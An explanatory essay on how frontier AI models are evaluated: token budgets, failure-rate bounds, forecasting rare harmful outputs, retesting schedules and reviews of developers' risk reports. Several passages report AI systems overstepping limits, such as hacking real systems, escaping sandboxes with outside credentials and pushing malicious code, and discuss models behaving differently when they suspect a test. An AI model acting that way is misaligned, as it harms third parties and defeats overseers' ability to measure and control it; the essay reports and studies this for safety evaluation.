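McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe a procedure that other evaluators can copy. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run's text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers.

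For each run, they noted how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The curve for a pass-or-fail benchmark is then

S(t) = runs with a first success within t tokens / all runs

One long run gives a result for every smaller budget too, so the whole curve costs no more than a test at the largest budget. To check whether the curve is still rising there, they compared the score at the token limit with the score at half the limit:

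g = (S(limit) − S(limit/2)) / log10(2)

If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million, g is about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a g below 1 point as a plateau. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all six had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

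A plateau can be weak evidence if the test is small. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, with five runs each per condition. If none of those 60 runs first succeeded between 5 and 10 million tokens, the measured g would be zero, but the true share of runs that succeed in that range could still be as high as 5%, which would make g about 17 points. The uncertainty is even larger than this because five runs at the same problem are not independent.

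S(t) also can't fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier success. Longer reasoning sometimes makes answers worse, so evaluators also need a curve for the model's final answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it.

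The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on feedback and the kind of task. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it was not. The larger gain is more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, and the smaller one to a user who can't check the answer. Splitting the tokens across several separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a code repository.

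Evaluators should report how much results vary over repeated runs. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded in at least two of five runs, and separately measured reliability as the share of runs that succeeded. A model that solves a task 20% of the time would pass the two-in-five test only about a quarter of the time, so for a dangerous ability, the number of successes on each task is more informative than whether the model passed.

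### Larger budgets that changed the conclusion

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a low token limit can understate a model's ability. AISI had been testing models on hacking exercises with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the 80% time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

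The larger budget also made progress look faster, because newer models gained more from it. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months from tests at the smaller budget. If that trend were also 60% steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and growth over a year would be about 17 times instead of about 6. The two estimates cover different periods, so this is only a rough guide.

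Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated network called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

Raising the token limit doesn't always improve scores much. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, raising it from 16 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, added only 0.3 points on average, while raising it from 64,000 to 5 million on *Humanity's Last Exam* added about 12. So no single multiple of the usual budget is right for every test. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

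### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Capability tests measure the best a model can do, while many safety tests check for something it should never do. If a model behaves well in all of 200 trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.5% on its failure rate at 95% confidence, which would allow up to 15,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

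This limit assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 3%. Repeating the same prompts is also a poor substitute for testing different ones. If a failure occurs only with 5% of prompts, a test with 20 prompts has a 36% chance of including none of those prompts, even if the evaluator runs each one ten times to reach 200 trials.

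Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to find four such failures in the company's own records. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. It missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

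The models had no opportunity to do this in most of those transcripts, so we can't conclude that they do it less than once in 100 million runs. A failure rate is useful only if the evaluator counts the occasions on which the model could have failed. When AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%.

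### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Counting failures discards information. Two prompts may both have received a safe answer even though one is a thousand times more likely than the other to produce an unsafe one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those differences to predict failures that a test has not yet shown. Their method has five steps:

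1. Collect a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, for example 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making a poison.
2. For each query, estimate p, the probability that an answer to it shows the harmful behaviour.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score is a 1-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest a 1-in-100 event.
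5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the straight line is equivalent to

−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants from the fit. In a made-up example, suppose the tenth most dangerous of 1,000 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the most dangerous once in 10,000. The exponent of ten has fallen from 6 to 4, and the formula multiplies it by the same two-thirds at every further tenfold increase.

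| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

With one answer per query, the 1,000-query test would have about a 0.02% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. On the same curve, that chance rises to roughly 10% for 100,000 queries and 70% for a million.

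The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, one of the three.

The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When it used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, but this fell to 72% over a wider range of sample sizes and models. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

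They also forecast how often a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before users arrive) would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad option more likely than not, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.14. This was a small advantage over the simpler method, which was off by 0.18.

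The method assumes that queries after deployment will resemble those in the test, but attackers try a new approach when one fails. It also assumes that ten queries are enough to estimate how the extremes are distributed. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but a popular model receives billions of queries.

Reasoning models make step 2 harder. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. A reasoning model writes a different chain of thought each time before it answers, so an evaluator has to sample many complete answers. With 100 answers per query, probabilities much below 1% are hard to measure. In a smaller experiment that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted in three quarters of cases whether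 the highest probability would exceed 50%.

### When a model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in use. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In the worst case, the model misbehaves only when its reasoning doesn't include the possibility that it is being tested. Only eight of 200 clean trials would then be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use would rise from 1.5% to about 31%. The true effect is probably smaller, since a model's reasoning can include that possibility without changing its behavior. But the evaluator can no longer tell how much evidence they have from the number of trials alone.

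A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes improvements hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment) in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. Better training or greater suspicion could explain the drop. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but after the 43-run incident they disagreed on whether training or awareness of the test made newer models behave better.

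An evaluator can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect, because the model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that make it suspicious may also be those that most tempt it to misbehave. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

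### When to test again

Retesting at set intervals limits how far a model can change unobserved, whatever the forecast was. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months. The company aimed for its tests to flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that had not been flagged in one test should not have been able to become dangerous before the next. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

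Evaluators who decided when to retest based on training compute alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. R1-Zero, for example, made large gains with very little compute compared with pre-training. Testing on a fixed schedule would have detected such gains, though possibly months late. Also testing after any new kind of training would have detected them sooner.

A large increase in the token budget should trigger retesting on its own. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to match the original. By that estimate, a fourfold increase in training compute is equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in the token budget, although the ratio varies between tasks. A developer that retests after quadrupling training compute should therefore also retest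 before allowing a token budget seven times as large.

The intervals between tests should also shorten when progress speeds up. If capabilities at Anthropic are advancing twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, six months now bring as much change as a year used to. Each new round should also repeat tests that an earlier model passed, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

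### Testing before anyone uses the model

Testing a model at public release is too late for some risks. The Claude models that broke into real systems were still being evaluated, and in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal tests showed large gains in programming and hacking. OpenAI based that decision on measurements of the unfinished model and did not need an accurate forecast.

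OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI-research abilities.

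Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and includes a review process before internal deployment. But the company has loosened its commitments about how it will respond to a bad result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a charge by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the third version of its policy abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when a threshold turns out to be badly chosen, but it also means that outsiders can't predict what the company will do when a model crosses one.

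For risks from misalignment, METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at release. Regular assessments can cover models that only staff use, and they don't have to finish before a launch.

### How large a margin?

A safety margin is the distance between the level at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. It has to cover what the test may have missed and how much models may improve before the next test. Suppose a developer wants extra safeguards in place before a model reaches a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, and retests every three months. The developer can roughly estimate the margin it needs from the sizes of error found in this field.

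| Reason for the margin | Example | Doublings of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget too small | 2 hours measured, 14 with a larger budget | 2.8 |
| Uncertain measurement | Estimate of 12 hours, upper limit of 66 | 2.5 |
| Growth before the next test | One doubling every 1.8 months, twice the recent rate | 1.7 |

Together, the three errors add up to about seven doublings, a factor of roughly 120, so the developer would have to act when its test showed a horizon of 1.3 hours. A real margin could be smaller, because the examples come from different tests and all three errors are unlikely to be this large at once.

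Better testing reduces it much further. If the developer uses the larger token budget, the first row disappears and the developer can wait until 9 hours, or until about 20 hours if it also retests every month. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks twice that long, at 40 hours, so a developer with this rule would already need the safeguards.

The measurement may also set no upper limit on the model's ability. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the tasks were too few and too easy to show how much the model could do. METR judged from this and other evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Without an upper limit, a developer has to base its margin partly on judgment.

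An early-warning threshold gives little warning when its margin is narrower than the uncertainty, because models may cross it unnoticed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

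### METR's review of the misalignment risk

Anthropic also argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

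These reservations matter more for the next model than for the ones under review. If a model is judged safe because it can't do enough damage, that judgment becomes less reliable as capabilities grow. The time horizon has recently been doubling in under four months.

A method that is likely to miss a high risk provides little reassurance when it reports a low one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method is always right when the risk is low. If it misses one in ten high risks, a report of low risk reduces the chance that the risk is high to about 1%. If it misses six in ten, the chance is still about 6%.

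The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

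METR had raised similar doubts before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also judged that Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

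Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can so other scientists can reach their own conclusions. In the meantime, a developer can treat a finding of low risk as temporary and, when publishing it, set a date for the next review.

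### What caution costs

Large token budgets are expensive mainly on hard tasks. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the one before. Five runs on each of its 71 exercises, at 50 million tokens a run, use up to 18 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs about $18,000, compared with $900 at a limit of 2.5 million tokens a run.

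Either sum is small for a company that trains such models, but the cost grows quickly with longer tasks. A recent model used up to a billion tokens in a single attempt to rebuild an existing program from scratch, and 100 tasks of that size with five runs each would cost $500,000 at the same price. Evaluators can save money by stopping early on tasks where more runs wouldn't change the result. AISI has released a tool called optstop to help them use computing power where it is most useful.

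Evaluators often have little time to test a model. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Longer access would allow more independent testing, but it could delay a release. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI delayed a model in August 2026, citing a safety review.

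Wide margins cause false alarms, and a developer that often stops for no good reason may start to ignore its own rule. It can decide whether to stop by comparing the cost of a delay with the harm the delay might prevent. If a month's delay costs $50 million and a serious incident would cost $10 billion, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an incident by more than half a percentage point. The developer needs only enough evidence to judge whether the reduction is larger than that, not an exact forecast. The calculation works less well for harms to people outside the company, which its own accounts may leave out.
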